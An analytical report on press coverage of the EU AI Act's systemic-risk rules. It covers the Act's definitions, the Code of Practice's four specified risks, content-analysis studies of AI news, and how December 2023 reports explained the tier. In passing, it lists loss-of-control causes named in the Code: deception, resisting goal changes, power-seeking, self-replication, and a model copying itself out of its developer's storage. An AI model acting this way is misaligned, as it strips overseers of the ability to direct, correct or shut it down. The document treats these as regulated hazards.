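# Catastrophic risk in press coverage of the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

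## The EU's systemic-risk rules and the hazards behind them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI. It bans a few uses and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that helps recruit staff or run an electricity grid. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every developer of such a model has to document it and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because those models may carry what the Act calls "systemic risk".

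The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, link systemic risk to biological and other weapons, attacks on computer systems and a loss of human control over AI. The same hazards appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Few people read either text, and most who know about the rules probably learned of them from a newspaper or a news agency. A journalist can describe the rules accurately without mentioning any of these hazards. To judge whether a news report passed on the reasons for the rules, a reader therefore needs to know something about what the texts contain and when a reporter could first have read them.

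### How a model enters the systemic-risk tier

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build on the model. The definition does not mention weapons, cyber-attacks or runaway models, so a journalist who quoted it word for word would give readers only broad categories of harm. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains systemic risks more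 plainly, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as easier development of chemical or biological weapons and problems of control over autonomous models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls under the systemic-risk rules if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations on numbers. Such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, according to the Commission's questions and answers. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose from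 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

This computing threshold measures the size of a training run, which only indirectly indicates how dangerous the resulting model might be. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the figure as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with tests of what models can do. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text, although its page on the obligations describes the threshold as under review. Reporters covering the December 2023 deal thus had a concrete number to print, but that number does not identify hazards such as weapons or loss of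 control.

Companies with a model in the tier have to notify the Commission. Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full, then gives them four duties:

1. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
2. They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing, selling or using the model.
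3. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.
4. They must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it depends on.

These duties are short and abstract. Article 55 does not list the hazards to test for, but the Code of Practice does. Of the Code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models in the systemic-risk tier. When it came out, the tier included models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led its drafting.

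A company that follows the chapter writes a safety framework and shows it to the AI Office. Before placing a model on the market, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. Companies that do not sign must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show compliance, but not conclusive proof of it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, and reports that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Calling the Code voluntary is accurate, but it can mislead readers into thinking that companies are free to ignore the hazards it covers.

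### Which hazards the texts name

Recital 110 contains the Act's fullest list of systemic risks. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page starts with broad effects: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists more specific risks that "international approaches have so far identified", including lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tools for offensive cyber operations, problems of control when a model's behaviour departs from human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy, with no sign that they matter less, and ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

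The final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess for every model in the tier. It lists the rest of this material as examples to consider when a company looks for further risks.

| Hazard | Recital 110 of the Act | Safety and Security chapter |
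|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Lower barriers to entry, including for developing, acquiring or using weapons | Specified risk: enabling attacks or accidents |
| Cyber offence | Help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Specified risk: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks |
| Loss of control | Unintended control problems; self-replication; training other models | Specified risk: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
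| Manipulation and disinformation | Disinformation that threatens democratic values | Specified risk: strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy | Named | Examples to consider |
| Major accidents, disruption of critical sectors | Named | Examples to consider |
| Environmental damage, concentration of power | Absent | Examples to consider |

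The chapter's definitions are more detailed than the recital's. The weapons risk covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons, or that make the weapons more harmful. The possible causes of loss of control include a model's deception, resistance to having its goals changed, and "power-seeking behaviour". A separate appendix lists features that contribute to a risk being systemic: the harm can arrive faster than safeguards can follow, it is hard or impossible to reverse, or a small number of people can set it off. These features fit an engineered pandemic more closely than a chatbot that gives worse answers in some languages.

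Both texts also cover risks short of catastrophe. The chapter's examples of further risks include harm to public mental health, freedom of expression and non-discrimination, as well as sexual images made without consent. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, companies must always assess the four specified risks and must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A journalist who explains "systemic risk" through disinformation or discrimination is therefore accurate, but the story leaves out weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, which together make up the catastrophic-risk rationale for the tier.

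Harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list, but it falls outside the catastrophic-risk rationale as understood here because most of the worry is about elections and rights rather than mass casualties. A campaign aimed at "high-stakes decision-makers" could still have grave results.

### When reporters could read them

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached their deal on the Act late on Friday 8 December 2023. Reporters that weekend had press releases and what the negotiators told them. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions "very powerful models that could pose systemic risks" and lists duties such as model evaluation, adversarial testing and the monitoring of serious incidents. It doesn't mention weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control, and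 its link to the Commission's questions and answers is marked "update available shortly". The Council's own release, reprinted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), opens with safety, fundamental rights, and investment in AI.

The full agreed text was not yet public. Lawyers who summarised the deal in Internet and Technology Law's *EU Reaches Agreement on New “AI Act”* (2023) warned that they were describing the agreement as they understood it. In *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*, Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that the two sides still had details to work out in the coming days.

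According to the chronology in European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Recital 110 was public in its final form by then, and a reporter who followed the March vote could probably have found the wording sooner.

The Code went through several public drafts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was available by March 2025 and already had a safety and security part that applied only to the tier. The Act required a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but the drafters missed that date, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July. Thirteen independent experts developed it, according to the Commission's announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's press material had changed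 by then. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted a passage from the Commission's press release that gives the "development of chemical or biological weapons" and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risk.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market got a further two years, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

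These dates affect how much can be inferred when a story omits the hazards. If a story from 9 December 2023 mentions "systemic risk" but names no hazard, the most likely explanation is that its author was working from a press release that named none either. Specialist reporters could have added the hazards, since an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England had discussed such hazards only a month before, but they would have had to make the connection themselves. By July 2025 the hazards were in the law, the Code and the press release, so an omission then is better evidence that the reporter or editor chose to leave them out.

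### Four levels of mention

News reports differ in how much of this reasoning they include, and a yes-or-no measure would hide most of the difference. The scale below therefore has four levels of mention, illustrated with invented sentences.

1. Term only. The report contains "systemic risk" or an equivalent label and does not explain it. "Models deemed to pose a systemic risk will face additional obligations."
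2. Harm in general words. The reader learns that something bad could happen on a large scale, but not what. "Makers of the most powerful models will have to guard against serious harm to public safety."
3. Hazard named. A weapon, a cyber-attack or a loss of control appears in the report, without being the reason for the rule. "The EU has agreed rules for the most powerful AI models. Some scientists fear that AI could one day help terrorists to make a virus."
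4. Hazard given as the reason for the rule. "Brussels is imposing extra tests on the most powerful models because they could help people to build biological weapons."

A report gets the highest level that any sentence in it reaches. The line between the third and fourth levels is the hardest to draw. "Companies must check whether their models could help someone to make a nerve agent" doesn't explicitly give a reason for the rules, but its purpose is clear, so it belongs at the fourth level. A bare entry in a list of topics that the Code covers belongs at the third. Stories that explain the tier only through bias or disinformation stay at the second level, even if they are accurate, because the scale tracks only the catastrophic-risk rationale. The level does not reflect prominence, since a fourth-level sentence may be in the headline or in the last paragraph, where fewer people will see it.

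When applying the scale, it is easy to mistake the cybersecurity duty for a mention of cyber offence. The fourth duty in Article 55 requires companies to protect the model from thieves and intruders, whereas cyber offence is the danger that someone will use the model to attack others. The law treats these as separate matters, and recital 114, reproduced on the law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, lists reducing systemic risks and protecting the model as two aims. They overlap, since a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and Samwald and colleagues included among "insider threats" a model that copies itself out of its developer's storage. But a reader who learns only that companies must "ensure cybersecurity" will think of passwords and firewalls, so that sentence counts as no mention of cyber offence. The Commission's release of December 2023 also uses the word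 "cybersecurity", but as a requirement for high-risk systems, a different category from models with systemic risk.

The term "systemic risk" is also misleading, because it sounds like an explanation. Many readers know it from finance, where it means that the failure of one bank could bring down others. People who follow technology policy may know it from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where it covers matters such as illegal content and effects on elections. Neither meaning suggests bioweapons, so a report that repeats the term without explaining it is still at the first level.

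The news reports that follow were gathered by hand, not sampled at random from a complete archive. The tally shows what particular outlets published at particular moments and can reveal patterns worth checking, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of all coverage that reached any given level. A difference of a few reports between two episodes may come from which stories the search found. Stories from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press count once, however many newspapers reprinted them, so the tally does not measure how many readers each one reached.

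## What content analyses of newspapers have counted

Researchers often use content analysis to study what newspapers emphasise. They collect articles by a fixed rule, label the articles or passages using a list of codes such as "privacy" or "jobs", and count the codes. Because the sample includes ordinary days as well as memorable ones, the counts can show proportions, which a hand-gathered set of stories cannot.

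None of the closest studies coded coverage of the EU's systemic-risk rules separately. The nearest examined how Spanish newspapers reported the whole AI Act and found that fewer than 1% of passages dealt with existential risk, the danger that AI could end humanity or cause civilisation to collapse. Studies of AI news in general found existential threats in 7 to 9% of the articles that report some harm. These figures are closer than they look, and none of them measures the catastrophic-risk rationale exactly.

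### Spanish newspapers on the whole Act

Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, examined four widely read Spanish news sites: El País, El Mundo, El Diario and El Español. They found 306 items from January 2020 to August 2024 that named the Act, then removed by hand any duplicates, incomplete texts, bare headlines and multimedia items with little text.

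They derived most of their codes from the articles themselves. A text-analysis program, ATLAS.ti, suggested codes, and the researchers checked that each passage matched its code, merging overlapping codes as they went. They ended with 58 codes for themes and nine for tone. They report 100% agreement between coders, but they reached it after several rounds of discussion, so the figure doesn't show whether two people working separately would have coded the passages the same way.

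Their main measure is the number of passages with a given code. In all, 3,965 passages had a theme code. A passage can have several, so the shares below do not add up to 100%.

| Theme | Passages | Share of 3,965 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in general | 488 | 12.3% |
| Security, cybersecurity and cybercrime prevention | 343 | 8.7% |
| Privacy and data | 277 | 7.0% |
| Biometrics | 206 | 5.2% |
| Bias | 199 | 5.0% |
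| Disinformation | 159 | 4.0% |
| Jobs | 135 | 3.4% |
| Damage to democracy and elections | 93 | 2.3% |
| Intellectual property | 64 | 1.6% |
| Mental health | 52 | 1.3% |
| Existential-philosophical risk | 32 | 0.8% |

Existential-philosophical risk is the rarest of the specific risks listed. Passages on privacy were almost nine times as common. The theme of human rights and European values, which is not in the table, had 450 passages.

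Risk in general was the most frequent theme, and Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that the newspapers portrayed the Act as a response to real dangers. Spanish readers therefore learned that the law existed because AI could do harm. They most often read about loss of privacy, discrimination and disinformation, which did motivate much of the Act.

### How much the Spanish figures can bear

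The 0.8% figure is a share of passages, and the share of articles could be much larger. Assuming all 306 items stayed in the corpus, each had about 13 coded passages on average. If the 32 existential-philosophical passages came from 32 different articles, about one article in ten mentioned such a risk, but if five long essays on the future of humanity supplied them all, fewer than 2% of articles did.

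The study also covers the entire law, and reporting in proportion to the law's text would discuss privacy and bias far more than weapons. Negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk tier only in December 2023, so for 47 of the study's 56 months reporters had no agreed tier to describe. The study period ends almost a year before the final Code of Practice appeared. A low share of existential passages between 2020 and 2024 therefore does not establish how journalists explained the tier once it existed.

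The paper reports no code for biological weapons or loss of control. Because the codes were developed from the articles, this is weak evidence that neither subject came up often. A frequent theme would probably have received its own code, while a few scattered mentions could have been coded as "risks in general" or "existential-philosophical". The "existential-philosophical" code covers both the fear of extinction and philosophical questions about what AI does to human beings, so some of its 32 passages may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

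Cyber offence is even harder to identify in the figures. The code with 343 passages covers the protection of systems, crime prevention and security in general, so it mixes cyber offence with ordinary cybersecurity. Only 53 passages combined cybersecurity or cybercrime with the general risk code, although a passage could describe an attack without carrying that code. Passages on security also had a positive tone (92) more often than a worried or alarmed one (70). This pattern fits articles that treat security as a benefit of the technology or the law. Counting all 343 passages as mentions of cyber offence would seriously overstate how often it appeared.

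The comparison of who appeared in the coverage has a similar gap. It covers technology companies and digital-rights organisations, such as European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, with 79 passages on corporate lobbying and 62 on digital activism. Scientists who warn of catastrophic risk are in neither group, so the study can't show how Spanish newspapers described them.

The entries on companies give some idea of what readers learned about general-purpose models. In stories about business and compliance, El Español reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama did not meet EU requirements, El Diario and El Mundo covered the possibility that OpenAI would withdraw from Europe, and El País reported that Meta did not offer its generative models there.

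### Tone and explanation

The paper's codes for tone also bear on whether newspapers explained the law. Of the 3,334 passages coded for tone, 1,094 were critical, 1,056 were positive, and 690 were concerned, warning or alarming. Only 49, or 1.5%, were educational or explanatory.

Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez regard this as the main failing of the coverage. In their view, the articles seem to address politicians, experts and interested organisations more than the ordinary users the Act is supposed to protect. They say the articles mix technical, legal and political vocabulary that journalists made little effort to explain.

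The shortage of explanation is consistent with many reports using a term like "systemic risk" without saying what it means, but the count is only indirect evidence of that. A code for tone describes how a passage is written, and a reporter can give the reason for a rule in one clause of an otherwise neutral paragraph. That clause would count as the highest level of mention without making the passage "educational".

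They also suggest that newspapers put sensational material first, by which they mean risks, security and rights. The counts support this only in part. Human extinction was an obvious subject for editors looking for drama, and well-known scientists and executives had publicly warned of it in 2023, but it has the fewest passages of any specific risk.

### Documents and news analysed together

Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of academic papers, and concluded that there were no systematic studies of media coverage of AI from a European perspective. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) comes close, and it appeared about a month before they submitted their own study. It traced how discussion of AI risk in EU policy documents and media articles shifted around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act.

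They combined close reading with topic modelling, in which software sorts a large body of text by subject. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, identify the tool as a guided version of BERTopic. The program turns each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the pieces with similar numbers, and lists the words typical of each group. In the guided version, researchers supply words for topics they expect to find. People then have to interpret the groups. When Golpayegani and colleagues applied BERTopic to EU policy texts, they found about 14% of the groups too incoherent to name.

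Kajava and colleagues found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the consequences of risks that occur at scale. The last theme is as general as the Act's definition of a systemic risk, and on the scale of mentions it would count only as harm in general words. "Cybersecurity" has the same ambiguity here as in the Spanish study.

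These findings describe official documents and news articles together, so an emphasis may come more from the Commission's writers than from journalists. Topic models also pick out subjects that come up often, so if one article in twenty had a single sentence about engineered viruses, the model might not identify engineered viruses as a separate topic.

The official texts became more legalistic during these years. Golpayegani and colleagues compared documents from before and after the Act, including the Code of Practice, and found a shift from ethical aims and vulnerable groups towards enforcement, documentation and risk assessment, though risk stayed prominent throughout. Reporters who took their subject and vocabulary from the newer documents would have read a lot about compliance, which may help explain why some coverage lists duties without the reasons for them.

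*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study of the period after ChatGPT's release, uses a different design that also hides the connection between rules and hazards. Human coders sorted 74 articles by subject, including 16 on ethics, ten on regulation and nine on risk. The example given for regulation is criticism of EU regulation, and the one for risk is an article that called ChatGPT a small step from artificial general intelligence and an existential risk to humanity. The counts for all subjects add up to 72, so the coders seem to have given each article only one subject. An article that justified the EU's rules by pointing to existential risk would have fitted both groups, and the counts don't show whether there was one.

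### AI risks in the news of 27 countries

Two international studies count the risks mentioned in AI news generally, not only in coverage of the Act. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world. They looked for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 using 41 keywords, from "ChatGPT" to "driverless car", and kept only those from national news outlets with a rating for political leaning. Paywalls and dead links made most of the articles inaccessible, leaving 42,853 from 27 countries.

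They then used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, in three steps:

1. It picked out articles that described an effect of AI on people or society.
2. It summarised every negative effect in those articles in one sentence each, which produced 47,731 statements from 16,312 articles.
3. It assigned each statement to one of about 30 kinds of risk, which the researchers grouped into broader categories.

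Two of the researchers had first sorted 1,060 statements by hand to develop the categories and test the model. They kept the six categories for which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the statements that the human coders had assigned. An article could count in several categories.

| Category | All articles reporting harm | Europe | Hazard from the Act's catastrophic-risk rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | 52.2% | None |
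| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 34.3% | Cyber-attacks |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | 16.0% | None |
| Content safety | 8.3% | 11.5% | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | 9.0% | Loss of control |

Environmental risks came last, at 1.9% of all articles. Existential risk received more attention in Europe and the Middle East than in other regions. Allaham and colleagues describe it as a small but not insignificant part of the reporting, and find journalists more concerned with harms already visible in society.

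These percentages are shares of the articles that reported a harm. Existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles. The European figure of 9.0% is a share of articles, while the Spanish figure of 0.8% is a share of passages, so the two are not directly comparable. If the 32 Spanish passages were in 32 separate articles, those articles would make up about 10% of the Spanish corpus, slightly more than the European share. The two studies therefore do not prove that reporters wrote less about existential risk when the subject was the Act.

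A bigger problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the hazards behind the systemic-risk tier are spread across three categories that also cover other subjects. Instructions for making a biological weapon fall under content safety, together with hate speech and sexual images of children. Cyber-attacks count as criminal activity, which is in the same category as privacy violations and bias. Of these hazards, only loss of control is in the existential category. A further category, for failures and misuse of AI in critical systems, might have included some relevant cases, but the researchers left it out because GPT-4o performed too poorly on it.

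The 1,060 hand-sorted statements give a rough idea of scale. Of these, 38 were about existential risk, 12 about violence and extremism, which includes weapons, and 11 about criminal activities, which includes cyber-attacks. Even if all 61 concerned a catastrophic hazard, they would make up less than 6% of the sample. Economic risks had 140 statements. Some statements about mass harm could have been sorted under other codes, such as safety, but there is no sign that the counts missed a large amount of reporting on weapons.

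The existential figure also comes from a prompt with a faulty definition. The instructions to GPT-4o printed with the paper define existential threats in terms of unequal access to AI, fairness and accountability, which nearly repeats the definition of ethical risks. The model apparently relied on the label instead, since in the test it found 95% of the statements that human coders had called existential. But the coders disagreed with about a quarter of its existential labels, so the true share may be a little lower than 7.2%.

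Most of the European articles in this study, 4,846 of 7,081, came from the United Kingdom. Ireland supplied 1,320, Germany 253, France 217 and Italy 26, while Spain and the Netherlands supplied none. All the articles were in English, so those from Germany and France came from outlets that write largely for foreigners. The results therefore show little about what readers of the main German, French or Italian newspapers learned.

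### Six countries and a different set of categories

The other study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), compared the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, none of which is in the EU. It collected articles in largely the same way over the same period and ended with 12,385 that reported a negative effect of AI. This time the categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven domains.

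The largest category in the United States and South Africa was socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 37.4% and 44.7% of articles. In the other four countries it was misuse by malicious actors, which reached 38.0% in the United Kingdom. That category covers disinformation and surveillance, cyber-attacks and weapons that could cause mass harm, and fraud, so an article about a celebrity's voice faked for an investment scam counts the same as one about a terrorist's new pathogen. The British figure is therefore not strong evidence that readers there heard about weapons and hackers.

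The domain for safety, failures and limitations, at 18.9% in the United Kingdom and 20.1% in the United States, is just as mixed. It covers AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, which is essentially loss of control, but also systems that are unreliable or hard to explain. GPT-4o used definitions of the narrower subjects, but the published results are totals for the seven domains. It matched human coders well, scoring 0.90 out of 1 in a test on 300 statements, so the difficulty comes more from the broad categories than from sorting mistakes.

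Some of the reporting that the researchers quote in the misuse category suggests that weapons were a small part of it. Right-leaning American outlets wrote about governments that would use AI to suppress conservative opinion. Left-leaning outlets wrote about the spread of far-right content and false claims of voter fraud. The researchers found very few articles in left-leaning outlets about AI possibly advising terrorist groups on biological weapons.

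### Outlets on the left and on the right

An outlet's political leaning seems to affect which risks it covers. Across the 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. The ratings of political leaning came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website that grades news sources. The contrast on other subjects was larger in Europe than in any other region. European left-leaning outlets mentioned legal and rights-related risks in 52.1% of their articles, compared with 34.3% for European outlets as a whole. The researchers think the debate about fundamental rights in the AI Act may be one cause. However, left-leaning outlets made up only 2.5% of the European sample, so the 52.1% figure is based on few articles.

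The six-country study compared left-leaning and right-leaning outlets only for the United States. Both covered the safety of AI systems, but left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with crude safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the annihilation of humankind and the loss of control over civilisation.

The Spanish study found a similar but less clear pattern. El Español and El Mundo, which Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez class as liberal, gave slightly more space to risks, while the progressive El País and El Diario emphasised human rights and ethics. Earlier British findings are mixed. According to Allaham and colleagues, a 2018 study by Brennen and colleagues linked right-leaning outlets with economics and national security and left-leaning ones with discrimination and privacy, but Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in headlines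 about ChatGPT and AI five years later.

These differences can distort comparisons between episodes of EU coverage. A collection that includes more right-leaning outlets in a later year than in an earlier one could show a rise in mentions of loss of control even if no newspaper mentioned it more often.

### Whether anyone has coded the systemic-risk tier

To measure the catastrophic-risk rationale directly, a study would have to select reports about the rules for the most powerful models and record which level of mention each one reached. These researchers did neither. They had other aims, such as finding out which risks newspapers rank highest or how they portray companies and campaigners.

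Research on other European newspapers has mostly been broader still. Allaham and colleagues cite studies of the German and Dutch press, and note that such work usually maps the general discussion of AI and rarely concentrates on risk. In 2020, Vergeer reported that Dutch business newspapers were more favourable to AI than national ones. The German work includes a 2022 report by Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski and a 2024 paper by Meißner on how news media covered ChatGPT. The Dutch study and the 2022 report predate the tier. A count of how German, French, Italian or Dutch newspapers explained the tier may still exist elsewhere.

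None of these counts includes a news report on the final Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. The Spanish articles end in August 2024 and the two international collections in October 2024, while *Setting the AI Agenda* and *Post-GPT Policy* both came out before the Code.

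## Reports of the December 2023 deal and the computing threshold

The published counts mix the systemic-risk tier with the rest of the Act. News reports from the days after the deal of 8 December 2023 show more directly what readers learned about the tier. Of sixteen such reports, fifteen mentioned it in some form, and several listed what companies would have to do. Only one, from the Associated Press (AP), named biological weapons or cyber-attacks. The AP is an American news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, and the sentence naming these dangers appeared in very different places on the page depending on the outlet.

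### The AP sentence about bioweapons

AP published several versions of Kelvin Chan's report that weekend. The fullest, at 23 paragraphs, is available from Michigan Public as *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*. Writing about AI in general, Chan described it in the opening sentence as a technology that has "spurred warnings of existential dangers to humanity", and in the tenth paragraph he mentioned fears for jobs, privacy, copyright "and even human life itself".

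The tier first appears in paragraph 17, where Chan reported that the most advanced foundation models, those that pose "systemic risks", would face extra scrutiny. Their developers would have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, put cybersecurity measures in place and report on energy efficiency. In the single sentence of paragraph 18, Chan wrote that researchers had warned that people could misuse powerful foundation models to spread disinformation and manipulate the public online, to carry out cyberattacks or for the "creation of bioweapons".

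It is fairly reasonable to read this as the reason for the rules. Chan put "systemic risks" in quotation marks and did not define the term, so many readers probably took the next sentence as the definition. His list is also close to the official one, since manipulation, cyber offence and biological weapons fall under three of the four risks specified in the later Code of Practice. His list lacks only the fourth, loss of control.

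But Chan credited the warning to researchers, and he quoted no lawmaker or official who shared it. In the next paragraph, rights groups "also caution" about secrecy over training data, so the bioweapons sentence looks like one of two concerns from outside the negotiations. When Chan explained in paragraph 14 how foundation models came into the Act, he wrote only that lawmakers "pushed to expand it", without giving their motive. The report therefore belongs at the third level of mention, because it names hazards without making them the reason for the rule.

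Earlier versions of the story support this reading. City A.M.'s *EU agrees landmark deal on world's first Artificial Intelligence Act* dates from when officials had given "scant details". The only specific duty it lists for the top models is to disclose more information, such as the computing power used in training, but it already includes the bioweapons warning. AP replaced the duties once it had better information and left the warning almost untouched, so Chan probably had the warning as background before he knew what the rules required. A small edit in the final version also loosened the link by dropping "these" from "these powerful foundation models", which in the City A.M. text meant the ones with systemic risks.

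### What editors did with the sentence

In City A.M., a London business paper, the warning stayed in paragraph 16 of 19, under a headline about a landmark deal. Other editors gave it more prominence. Arab News' *EU reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023) has two summary points directly below the headline. One announces extra scrutiny for the models with the biggest "systemic risks", and the other repeats the researchers' warning about disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons. In the body, these sentences are paragraphs 18 and 19 of 24. A reader would learn more about the purpose of the tier from the top of the Arab News page than from the first two-thirds of the AP story elsewhere. No other version comes so close to the fourth level, although this one still attributes the warning only to the researchers.

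SecurityWeek's *Europe Reaches a Deal on the World's First Comprehensive AI Rules* uses a shortened form of the sentence as its standfirst, the line between headline and story. SecurityWeek is a trade publication for computer-security staff, so its editors had an obvious reason to pick a line that mentions cyberattacks. The standfirst leaves out the tier, so people who read no further would learn about the hazard without learning that part of the law addressed it.

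The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, reposted the same story, Chan (2023), *EU agrees on landmark artificial intelligence rules*. The headline of its version continues "key safeguards but serious loopholes remain", an emphasis that matches the criticism from digital-rights groups at the end of Chan's report. These reprints of a single wire report gave readers quite different impressions of the law's purpose.

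The World Economic Forum (2023) reprinted the Reuters report of the deal and added its own summary points. One covers the stricter requirements for the systemic-risk tier, including model evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting. It names no hazard because the Reuters report named none.

### The other reports of the deal

The full Reuters report, by Foo and colleagues, listed six duties for "high-impact foundation models with systemic risk" but did not say what the duties should prevent. The same six duties appear in the same order, and in almost the same words, in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal. The release does not mention weapons, attacks on computer systems or loss of control. The closest it comes to giving a reason for the duties is a quotation from Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, who said the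 rules ensure that large models "do not present systemic risks to the Union". The Cyprus Mail printed the Reuters report, with the same list, for readers inside the EU.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, was no more specific. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) promised stronger requirements for "powerful models with systemic impacts across our EU Single Market", a phrase that suggests economic reach more than danger. The Financial Times quoted part of it. Its report mentioned "existential risks" only in the last of 14 paragraphs, as the subject of the safety summit that Britain had hosted the month before. A reader could easily have concluded that existential risk was a British concern and that the EU had regulated something else.

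Bloomberg published two reports by Jillian Deutsch, both of which *Fortune* carried. *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), published on the night of the deal, reported that developers of models with a systemic risk would sign a voluntary code of conduct. It compared the plan with the Digital Services Act, which steered readers towards that law's meaning of "systemic risk". It also mentioned "potential societal risks", but the phrase is too vague to lift the report above the first level. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), published the next morning, drew on an EU document and gave the most detailed list of duties in any of these reports, but it names no hazard either.

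Six more reports stay at the first level:

- ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023), from Italy's main news agency, has one sentence on "more stringent obligations" for models with systemic risks.
- Agence Europe, a news service for people who follow the EU institutions closely, listed the duties and explained the computing threshold.
- The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) repeats the Commission's phrase about "additional binding obligations".
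- Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, a *Fortune* newsletter, mentioned adversarial testing and rules on cybersecurity and energy.
- Manila Bulletin's *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* (2023), an unsigned agency story, refers to tougher requirements for "the more powerful models" without the term "systemic risk".
- Baccini (2023), in *The world's first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses*, for the Italian site Eunews, wrote that "high-impact" models would have to meet transparency requirements. Those apply to every general-purpose model, and Baccini left out the duties that set the tier apart.

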